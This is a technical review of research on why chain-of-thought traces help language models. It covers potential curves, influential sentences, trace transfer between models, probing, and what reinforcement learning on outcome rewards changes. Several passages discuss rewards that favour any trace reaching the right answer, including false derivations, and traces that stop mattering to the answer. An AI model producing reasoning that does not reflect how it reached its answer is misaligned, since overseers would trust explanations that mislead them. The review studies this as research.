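They use N = 128. If 32 of the 128 continuations succeed from one point in the trace and 96 succeed from a point one paragraph later, that paragraph has raised the potential from 0.25 to 0.75. Each estimate has a standard error of at most about 0.044.

Before the first word of the trace, the potential equals the model's average accuracy with a trace, not its accuracy when it answers directly, so changes in it show how one trace compares with others the same model might have written. Averaged over everything the model might write next, the potential stays the same, because continuations that raise it are balanced by those that lower it. Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average rises from token to token among traces that end correctly, but this follows from selecting the successful traces and would hold whatever the reason a trace helps.

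A stretch of text that leaves the potential flat may still be necessary, so the potential can't distinguish a reliable step of a computation from an idle remark. Suppose a model always gets 17 × 24 right when it writes out the partial products and always gets it wrong when it answers directly. The potential is 1 before the first line and after every line, although the model would fail without those lines. Bachmann and colleagues make the same point about a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but still has to do.

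To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to disturb the step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this by slightly changing the numbers in a step, and calls the step "true-thinking" if the change affects the model's answer and "decorative" if it has little effect.

A rise in the potential is also ambiguous. The new text may contain a value that later steps need, or it may make the model more likely to continue in a useful way. The potential shows where a model's success was uncertain, but someone still has to read the text to see what resolved the uncertainty.

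### Insights, tangents and guesses

Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. They kept the traces that ended correctly, left out problems that a model always solved, and measured the potential at 20 points in each trace. The table gives the share of traces with each of these features:

- **Insight:** the potential rises by more than 40 points from one point to the next, not counting the last two steps.
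- **Tangent:** it falls by at least 30 points, over any distance.
- **Late spike:** it is still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- **Monotone:** it never falls by more than 10 points from one point to the next.

| Model | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
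| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

Between a third and two thirds of the successful traces contained a sudden large rise, so the difficulty often lay in a few places. The last column is less reliable. By a rough calculation, if the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, sampling noise alone would produce a fall of more than 10 points in over half the curves. But noise can't easily explain the falls of 30 points, which were common in four of the six models. Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to have more erratic curves, but the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, had monotone traces about as rarely as Qwen3-0.6B.

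Some of the sharp rises came where a person would expect them. One older competition problem becomes easy with the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

With it, the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 is 28² + 3 × 28 + 1 = 869. In a geometry problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B's potential fell sharply while the model tried an inequality that gave too weak a bound. It then rose when the model noted that two sides must be equal, and again when the model found the root of a cubic equation.

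Other rises came at steps that look trivial. In the box problem, the last rise came at simple arithmetic that the model often got wrong, although it had just handled harder arithmetic. In another problem, the potential changed little while a model set up and simplified two equations and solved for one variable. It rose more when the model substituted that value to find the other variable and added the two. These rises fit the decomposition account, because one wrong value can spoil everything after it, however easy the step looks to a person.

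One rise in potential fits self-elicitation better. To solve one problem, Qwen2.5-7B had to find a set of exponents, which the binary form of a number determines. Its potential rose when the trace stated this, then rose again at the word "corresponding". Without that word, the model carried on with unnecessary calculations and got the exponents wrong. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word leads the model to write down actual values. The word contains no value, so it seems to have worked as a prompt, though this is a single example.

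Late spikes often came from lucky guesses. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a long trace that made no progress, then answered 80 and wrote that nothing before it supported this number. The answer was correct. Such guesses inflate pass@k, because one correct attempt out of k is enough to count as a success. But a late spike could also mean the last calculation was necessary and the model usually got it wrong, so the 5% threshold alone can't identify a guess. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, fewer than 2% of successful traces had a late spike.

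### A trace in which every part helps

Since ordinary traces contain so many detours, Bachmann and colleagues searched for traces without them. Their procedure builds a trace piece by piece:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next piece, all of the same length.
2. The researchers estimate the potential after each candidate by sampling continuations.
3. They keep the candidate with the highest potential, add it to the trace and start again, until the trace contains the answer.

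The resulting traces were more concise, and their potential rose fairly steadily. In one, Qwen2.5-1.5B made slow progress through steps it could do reliably, then improved sharply when it wrote that an unknown number had to divide 56.

These traces show that a model can write more direct solutions than it usually does, so some of its detours are unnecessary, at least on the problems shown. However, the search needs the correct answer to score each piece, and it favours any piece that makes success more likely, whether a stored value, a good plan or a lucky guess. With unlimited candidates, it would eventually pick one that states the answer. Bachmann and colleagues rely on the limited number of candidates to prevent this, and they present the method as a proof of concept because it takes so much computation.

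### Giving one model's trace to another

Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace and let them finish it. On AIME 2025, they gave Qwen3-0.6B partial traces from Qwen3-32B, a much larger model in the same family, and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On AIME 2024, they gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B part of the clean solution that Qwen3-235B had written after its long trace.

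The weaker models improved significantly when given as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace, and they solved problems they could not solve before. Their accuracy kept rising as they received more of the trace. Traces helped more when both models came from the same family, but Qwen3-0.6B also benefited from gpt-oss-20b's traces, which look quite different.

This is strong evidence against one version of self-elicitation, in which a trace is a prompt fitted to the quirks of the model that wrote it. If that were so, gpt-oss-20b's traces should do little for Qwen3-0.6B. At least part of the useful content must be information that either model can use, though it need not be a partial result. A hint such as the identity above would help almost any model that knows some algebra.

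The transferred text might also contain the answer, since a reasoning model often finds an answer early and then spends a long time checking it. Bachmann and colleagues do not report testing whether the text contained the answer, but Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reasoning that Travels*. They gave four weaker models traces from three stronger ones, in ten steps from the first tenth of each trace to the whole trace. At each step, the weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning first.

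The two conditions gave very different results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. When the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first successes came only when the correct answer already stood in the text. When they could continue, 88.1% came before it appeared. (Both figures leave out problems that the stronger model got wrong or the weaker one never solved.)

The second figure partly reflects what the weaker models could do alone. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, solved 45.6% of these problems with its own traces. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 cases in which the weaker model failed without help but succeeded with it before the answer appeared in the text. They used a language model to classify what the text had contributed by that point. In 235 cases, it was mainly an approach, such as a useful way to represent the problem or split it into cases. In 234, it was mainly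 concrete progress, such as a derived equation or a partial calculation. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The researchers checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 42, so the near-even split is approximate.

An approach can evidently help a model a great deal without supplying the results of a calculation, as self-elicitation predicts. But on AIME, models that answered right after reading the approach hardly ever succeeded, which suggests that it does more than draw out an answer the model could produce in one pass. The hint seems to lead the model to a workable procedure, and the model then has to write out the steps. A reasoning model may also answer poorly when its trace stops abruptly, which would exaggerate the contrast, but probably not by enough to explain it.

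The balance was different on other tests. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, when models had to answer immediately, 64.4% of first successes came before the answer appeared in the trace, probably because the weaker models already knew many of the answers. On ZebraLogic, whose puzzles ask for a whole grid of facts, models that answered immediately needed to see an average of 82.8% of the grid before they got it right, while models that could continue reasoning needed only 37.7% and derived the rest themselves.

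*CoT-X* (2025), which tested transfer among DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, also found that traces worked better within a model family. Across families, R1 traces helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped R1 models. Decomposition doesn't predict either pattern if the receiving models are equally able to do the remaining steps. Some of the benefit may depend on a familiar format or style, which would be a limited form of self-elicitation.

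### Sentences that change the course

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for influential sentences in 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. The traces averaged 144 sentences and came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem.

For each sentence S, they sampled 100 continuations of the trace that included S. They also stopped the trace just before S and sampled 100 continuations in which the model wrote something else, keeping only those whose next sentence differed enough in meaning. The importance of S is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

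importance(S) = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began with a shortcut, multiplying five base-16 digits by four bits each to get 20 bits. This is wrong because the first 6 needs only three bits (110). Over sentences 6 to 12, the chance of a correct answer steadily declined. In sentence 13, the model turned to converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. It then calculated that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits. This contradicted its earlier answer, and the model found the mistake.

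Across the traces, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had more influence than sentences stating recalled facts or calculations. A plan such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula" contains no result, so the influence of plans looks like evidence for self-elicitation.

However, like the potential, the measure is biased against calculations. If an experimenter removes the sentence that calculates 419,430, the model will probably calculate it again a sentence later and reach the same final answer. The model may still need the value, even though it can replace the sentence. The measure also credits a plan with the effects of every calculation it leads to. When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations changed its answers the most. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would have missed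 the plan's importance, because the plan did not help until the model carried it out.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the network. Each layer contains several attention heads, which collect information from selected earlier positions. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. In a third method, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence.

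The methods agreed only loosely. The rank correlation between the effects of blocking a sentence and of resampling it averaged 0.20, although it was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. A sentence's position affects how much attention it receives, and a network with some of its attention blocked may behave in ways it otherwise never would. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention method on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter imitation of R1 and also found that many of the influential sentences were plans or reflections, but that method has the same weakness.

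### What happens in one pass without a trace

To answer "Where was the author of *Dracula* born?" without first writing out its reasoning, a model has to get from the book to Bram Stoker and from Stoker to Dublin in one pass through the network. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues studied such questions and found that early layers identified the linking entity, here Stoker, and later layers used it to find the answer. This account comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside networks.

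Many failures occurred because the network identified the linking entity too late, presumably after the layers that could have supplied the second fact had run. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying internal values from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the network continue from there. This corrected many wrong answers.

Writing "Bram Stoker" in a trace should fix the same fault, since the next pass can start from the name. The gain would come from decomposition, even though the question only requires recalling facts. This case also makes the two accounts harder to distinguish, because the model does compute the name without the trace, but too late in the pass to use it.

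Direct answers to such questions can also make a model look more capable than it is, because the model may have learned to associate *Dracula* with Dublin without going through Stoker. According to Pan and colleagues, one study found that performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts. Another found that Llama 2 models often recalled the linking entity but failed to apply it to the second fact.

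A network may also reach a result by a different method from the one it would write down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 in one pass. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. So a trace that shows a carry need not describe how the model would have done the sum without writing the trace. But the model gave this description after the answer, so the result doesn't show that a model fails to use a carry it has already written.

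### Whether answers read values from the text

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that use written steps. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers in a controlled setting and found attention heads specialised for repeating a step. Pan and colleagues explain that these heads look back at the latest written result and carry it forward, so a model that has written "Step 4" goes on to "Step 5". On the shelf problem, such a head would retrieve the previous arrangement. The text then serves as memory, as the decomposition account requires.

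Dutta and colleagues studied how a larger model from Meta's Llama 2 family handles questions that chain categories together ("every A is a B, and every B is a C"). According to Pan and colleagues, the study found attention heads in the early layers that move information between positions in the text. Bogdan and colleagues cite it as evidence of a shift between layers that mostly reflect what the model learned in training and layers that reason from the context.

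The most direct test of whether answers use written values is by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. The models wrote out each step and got nearly every answer right. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a variable's value from the network's internal values at one position and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes did this well:

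| Variable | Steps needed | Before the trace | During the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The values are single digits, so a random guess would be right about 10% of the time. The model had therefore made some progress on the easiest value while reading the question, but it had not worked out the answer. During the trace, the probes could read each value a few tokens before the model wrote it. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on a two-step version. A value could still have been present before the trace in a form that these simple probes can't read.

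Kudo and colleagues then replaced the internal values at one equation with those from a different problem, without changing the written text. If the final answer changed to the other problem's answer, the final answer must have depended on that equation. Replacing values in the trace often had this effect, but replacing values in the question had little effect. The replacement worked only at the step the model was writing or at the latest place where the text stated the information the model needed. For example, to write A = 1 + 5, the model used the line B = 5, not the original equation for B.

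This is some of the clearest evidence for decomposition in ordinary pretrained models, because it shows when the model computes a value and where the next step gets it from. But it covers only short arithmetic problems in a fixed format, and the prompt contained three solved examples of the same kind.

If each step uses the one before it, the order of the steps should matter. Yet Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that it hardly did once the trace was complete. They had a model write a trace, rearranged the text and asked a model to answer from the result. In one setup, with 1,500 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was as follows:

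| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words in random order | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The original trace | 84.2% |

Models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families gave similar results on three multiple-choice tests. Removing sentences that stated the answer made almost no difference. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so a trace does more than bring up the right subject. Wang and Wei conclude that a finished trace helps mainly through its words and short phrases.

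Their result is compatible with that of Kudo and colleagues because it concerns only how a model reads a finished trace. Once the text contains "B = 5", a model can find that value wherever it appears, but the model needed the value of C to write it. Shuffling a completed trace keeps nearly all the results of the computation, including those the model could reach only by working in order. To test whether order matters while a model is working, an experimenter would have to shuffle the steps written so far and let the model derive the next one.

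In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried to separate the information a trace gives the network about one problem from the trace's more general effects. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on simple word problems. They recorded the outputs of its attention heads while it wrote a trace, then inserted them into a run without a trace, just before the model answered. Inserting one head's output did little, but inserting the outputs of a selected set of heads moved the model's predictions towards those it made with a trace.

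Outputs recorded from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random values had none. Outputs from another problem can't contain this problem's partial results, so part of the trace's effect was general, as self-elicitation predicts. One of the two measures compares the whole range of possible next tokens, so the general effect may just be that the model became more likely to answer with a number. The other measures how far the correct answer scores above the closest alternative. A clear gain on that measure with outputs from another problem would be much better evidence that a trace can improve an answer without supplying any of its values.

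## What reinforcement learning teaches a model to write

Reinforcement learning determines what kind of trace a reasoning model writes. A short derivation shows that the reward favors neither stored partial results nor useful cues as such. If it favored one over the other, that would explain much of why traces help.

### What the reward measures

Training on checkable answers, as for R1, rewards only the final answer, with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Let x be the question, c a trace and y* the correct answer, and suppose that only one string counts as correct. Then π(c | x) is the probability that the model writes c, and π(y* | x, c) is the probability that it goes on to give the right answer, which is the potential of the finished trace. The expected reward is

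J = Σ π(c | x) × π(y* | x, c)

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. Training changes the network's weights in the direction that increases J. That direction is the gradient, which the product rule splits into two parts:

∇J = E[ π(y* | x, c) × ( ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, c) ) ]

Here E is an average over the traces the model writes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived this form in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* to train models without a program that checks the answers. The first part makes the trace more probable, and the second makes the right answer more probable once the trace is in the context. Both are weighted by how often the trace leads to the right answer. The formula has no term for whether the trace is true.

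Consider 17 × 24 again. Suppose a model can sometimes find the product in one pass, and that it writes each of two useful traces 20% of the time and something less useful the other 60%.

| Trace | How often the model writes it | Success afterwards | Success minus the average | Push on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" | 20% | 80% | +36 points | +0.072 |
| "I will work this out carefully" | 20% | 80% | +36 points | +0.072 |
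| Anything else | 60% | 20% | −24 points | −0.144 |

The average success rate is 44%. If the model had one adjustable score for each kind of trace, training would change each score in proportion to the trace's probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average. The scores for the derivation and the cue would change by the same amount. After one large training step, the model would write each of them about 33% of the time, and its accuracy would be about 60%. If the cue had succeeded 90% of the time, training would have raised its score more than the derivation's.

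A false derivation can earn the same reward as a correct one. In "17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58", both products are wrong, but their sum is 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the objective reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer.

Mistakes can still reduce the weight a trace gets in training. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a trace ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the right answer is 6. Given this trace, a model will rarely answer 6, so the trace gets very little weight. Some related methods give full weight to training the model on the reference answer after every trace, which would teach it to write 6 after a trace that says 7.

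The same model writes and reads the trace, so the trace only has to work for that model. The blog post *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers* describes this as rewarding a model for persuading itself. Although that description suggests self-elicitation, the objective also rewards traces that help by storing intermediate results, such as partial products, or only by being long. Only experiments can determine which kind of trace training produces.

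The difficulty of the question should affect which traces the reward reinforces, though. If no cue leads to the right answer in one pass, the reward can only reinforce traces that carry out some of the computation, and only if the model sometimes writes one. When every trace fails, the gradient is zero, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof of this for a family of these training methods.

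DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the clearest example of training on answers. DeepSeek started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. The model's traces began to mix languages, and readers often couldn't tell why the traces helped. Kambhampati and colleagues recount that DeepSeek then used additional data and filtering to make R1 mix English and Chinese less. The language mixing fits either account, because a partial product in a multiplication is just as useful in Chinese as in English.

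DeepSeek also drew attention to a trace in which the model wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input. This is a good reason not to take "aha" as a report of a realization, but the extra token can still change everything the model writes after it.

### Whether the base model could already do it

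Much of the research asks whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or releases existing ones. Evidence that it releases existing ones supports self-elicitation only if the base model could also have given the answer without computing anything in the trace. For example, a base model may already be able to multiply by writing partial products, and training may only make it do so more often. Training would then release an existing ability, but each trace would still work by decomposition.

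*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the main case for release. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving both up to hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts fell, apparently because training had made some rare solutions even rarer. Tests of programming and of mathematics with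 images gave similar results.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces for the grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one trace was correct throughout. The same was true for 23 of the trained model's 25. Luck therefore explains little of the result on that test. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

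Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's responses. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token on average. The base model's perplexity was as low on the trained model's responses as on its own more typical ones. The researchers conclude that training added no new ways of reasoning.

This last piece of evidence is weak because it comes from only two problems, and because an average over tokens can hide a few improbable choices, which might be the ones that solve the problem. Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, so that its perplexity is 1.11. If 20 of those tokens instead had a probability of 1%, the perplexity would rise only to 1.16, but the whole response would be about 10³⁹ times less probable.

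Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the traces of a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The teacher's traces can include steps that the student would never have written, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward steps that the student writes.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding on a smaller scale. It examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the untrained model answered each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of its attempts were right. This suggests that short training mostly made the model more reliable at using abilities it already had, though longer training seemed to add modest improvements in reasoning.

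If training only made a model's most likely traces more frequent, researchers could get the same effect without a reward. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each response to some power. With a power of 4, two responses with probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at about 84% and 16%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with reinforcement learning on three base models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, tested with two of the models, it brought no consistent gain. The difference makes sense because power sampling selects traces for already being likely, not for succeeding as a reward does.

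### Finishing on time and making fewer mistakes

A model can also gain accuracy by finishing its answer before it runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this from other improvements in 20 publicly released models. All of them had started from models that already wrote long traces. The study divides each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing:** the model more often gives an answer within the token limit.
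- **Reliability:** its finished answers are more often right.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model finished all eight times and got wrong every time. The measure subtracts successes in the opposite direction, to allow for chance.

Leaving reach aside, suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers before training and half of those are right, so its accuracy is 30%. After training, it finishes 90%, and 55% of those are right, so its accuracy is 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points (0.30 × 0.55) come from finishing more answers and 3 points (0.60 × 0.05) come from greater reliability.

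At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. To test whether the starting models lacked ability or only needed more tokens, Yang picked problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher, then gave the starting models 64,000 tokens to solve them.

| Token limit at which Yang chose the problems | Starting models at that limit | Trained models at that limit | Starting models with 64,000 tokens |
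|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 44% | 68% | 80% |
| 8,000 | 38% | 65% | 59% |

Extra room therefore removed most or all of the difference. Training partly taught the models to keep their traces short enough to fit, which is neither a new ability nor a better cue. The models did much better when they had room to finish the work in the trace, which suggests that they needed to complete it there.

The starting versions of sixteen of the models nearly always finished within the limit used in training. These models gained mostly in reliability, which rose by an average of 3.2 points on physics problems. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up after further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

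Eight attempts are too few to find a model's limits, so the starting model will miss problems it could sometimes solve, which makes reach look larger. The main physics set makes reach look smaller because it left out problems that one starting model never solved. But reach also stayed small on a separate set of 671 physics problems chosen without that filter.

Small improvements in the reliability of each step matter a great deal in a long computation. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step would raise the share of fifty-step traces that are entirely correct from about 61% to about 78%. Training would then have given the model no new ability, and the gain would still depend on steps that use earlier steps.

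### Reports of new abilities

By the same arithmetic, whether training appears to release an existing ability or create a new one depends on the length of the problem. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 correct steps. If the base model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 0.004% chance of solving the problem in one attempt and only about a 1% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the trained model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has about a 37% chance in a single attempt. A test with 256 attempts would usually count this as a problem that only the trained model can solve, although that model has learned no new kind of step.

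Several studies report that training extends what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) designed a training curriculum around the limits of the base model. Across Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models and 10.3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary training therefore left pass@256 about half a point below the base models, much as Yue and colleagues would expect.

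This is good evidence that the narrowing found by Yue and colleagues comes from how people train models, and that the reward itself doesn't require it. It doesn't show whether the newly solved problems required new steps or longer chains of familiar ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue for longer chains, with models learning new skills by composing old ones. Such composition fits the decomposition account especially well, because g has to produce a value before f can use it.

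*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) likewise reports that prolonged training lets models solve more problems. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics with the 8,000-token limit used in its training. By the main measure, the whole gain came from finishing more answers within the limit, although ProRL v2 was also somewhat more reliable on problems that both it and the comparison model finished. A test of one model outside its main field can't refute the claim about longer training, but it shows that a token limit can make an old ability look new.

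### The words that training changes

Zhang and colleagues looked for the choices that raise accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it before and after training on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then generated text with the base model while running the trained model alongside it. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions. They also tried simpler changes that didn't use the trained model's tokens.

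| What wrote the response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Starting the response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. The word is the same for every problem and contains no partial result, so this is clearly elicitation. Repeated tests of the base model varied by about two points, so the 3.2-point gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Adding a second word ("Alright, I") lowered accuracy to 11.6%.

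Borrowing the trained model's later choices as well raised the score another 5.2 points beyond what the opening achieved. The base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens on its own and 6,217 with the borrowed choices, compared with 6,504 for the trained model. Since the base model wrote most of the longer responses itself, the few borrowed choices seem to have elicited a longer computation, though the study did not separately test how much of the gain required the extra length.

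The borrowed tokens may not all be cues. Among 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about 2% of the textual changes replaced numbers, and some of these corrected values that broke a condition of the problem. About three quarters replaced ordinary words with others. Any of these words might reflect a decision the trained model made after processing the whole problem, so the base model may have received part of the solution as well as a better style.

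In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found habits such as checking and backtracking in base models before any reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such habits. Both findings suggest that reinforcement learning releases an existing ability. But an existing habit can still lead to new computation. In one response, a model adds 404 and 405 to get 809, then writes "Wait" and considers whether it has counted some cases twice. The word cues the check, which then uses the 809 the model has already written down.

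The failed rules support the idea that timing matters. Forcing "Wait" after certain formulas cut accuracy by more than half, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening cut accuracy to nearly zero. The trained model itself wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, so the word alone can't explain its success. Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairer test but did not run it. It would insert "Wait" only where the trained model would have written it, and compare this with a rule that inserts it equally often elsewhere.

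Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) found that the word "Wait" can make a model continue its reasoning. A reasoning model may benefit because training has taught it what to write next, which a base model has not practiced. But using more of these words does not always help. In a small training run by Yang, reinforcement learning halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually" per solution, and the model remained equally reliable on problems it finished both before and after training.

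### Rewards that do not track the right answer

If a reward mainly brings out habits the model already has, it may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this with rewards that don't reliably track whether an answer is correct. Yang's review reports that such rewards produce much of the usual gain, and that training on a single example gives most of the gain that a full dataset does.

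A model can't learn much mathematics from a single example, and a reward unrelated to correctness gives it no information about which steps are right. If all traces receive the same reward on average, the formula for the gradient doesn't consistently raise the probability of any trace relative to the others. Any gain must then come from side effects of the training method that strengthen the model's existing tendencies. This would help only if those tendencies were useful, so a method that works with one family of models may not work with another.

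These results are strong evidence for release, but they don't establish how the released traces help. During reinforcement learning, a model that had sometimes written out its calculations might begin to do so every time. Its accuracy would rise because of a habit it already had, and it could still need those calculations to answer correctly.

The same question arises when models learn from demonstrations. Li and colleagues made a general claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, Not Content, Is What Matters*. "Structure" could support either account. If it means the look of a careful solution, a trace may work as a cue. If it means that each step follows from the previous ones, a model that learns the structure has learned to decompose, even from examples with wrong numbers. The tennis-ball example with a false sum works in this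 second way.

### Traces that training leaves unused

The second part of the gradient trains the model to answer better given the question and the trace. The model can improve at this by learning to answer from the question alone. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, including puzzles, geometry and operations on grids of numbers.

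They cut each trace after its first token, then its second, and so on, and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer at each point. Their score for causal importance is

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where T is the length of the trace, pₖ is the probability of the answer after k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A low score means that the answer was already about as likely near the start of the trace as at the end.

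Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and on 18 tasks it ended below 0.1. Accuracy still improved on many of them. On one task that required a series of matrix operations, the traces shrank to vague plans while the answers got better.

Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer the same tasks without a trace. On tasks where the original traces had become both unimportant to the answer and uninformative to another model, direct training did better by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, training with a trace did better by 18 points. The reward had therefore produced useful traces on some tasks, but on others it had improved the direct answer and the trace contributed little.

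The tasks in the second group can still have steps. For eight tasks whose traces had become nearly useless, Yu and colleagues trained the model on worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before the reinforcement learning. They left the final answers out of this training. With 64 or 512 examples, the traces' causal importance rose to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and the model wrote out each intermediate matrix. Accuracy, which had leveled off at about 30%, reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of examples.

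With the reward alone, the model had not learned this better solution, probably because it rarely wrote such traces by itself. The result supports decomposition, since accuracy rose along with the use of written intermediate values that the answer depended on. But the examples also taught the model how to do the tasks, so part of the gain could have come from knowing the procedure, whether or not the model needed to write it out.

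### Answering from the trace alone

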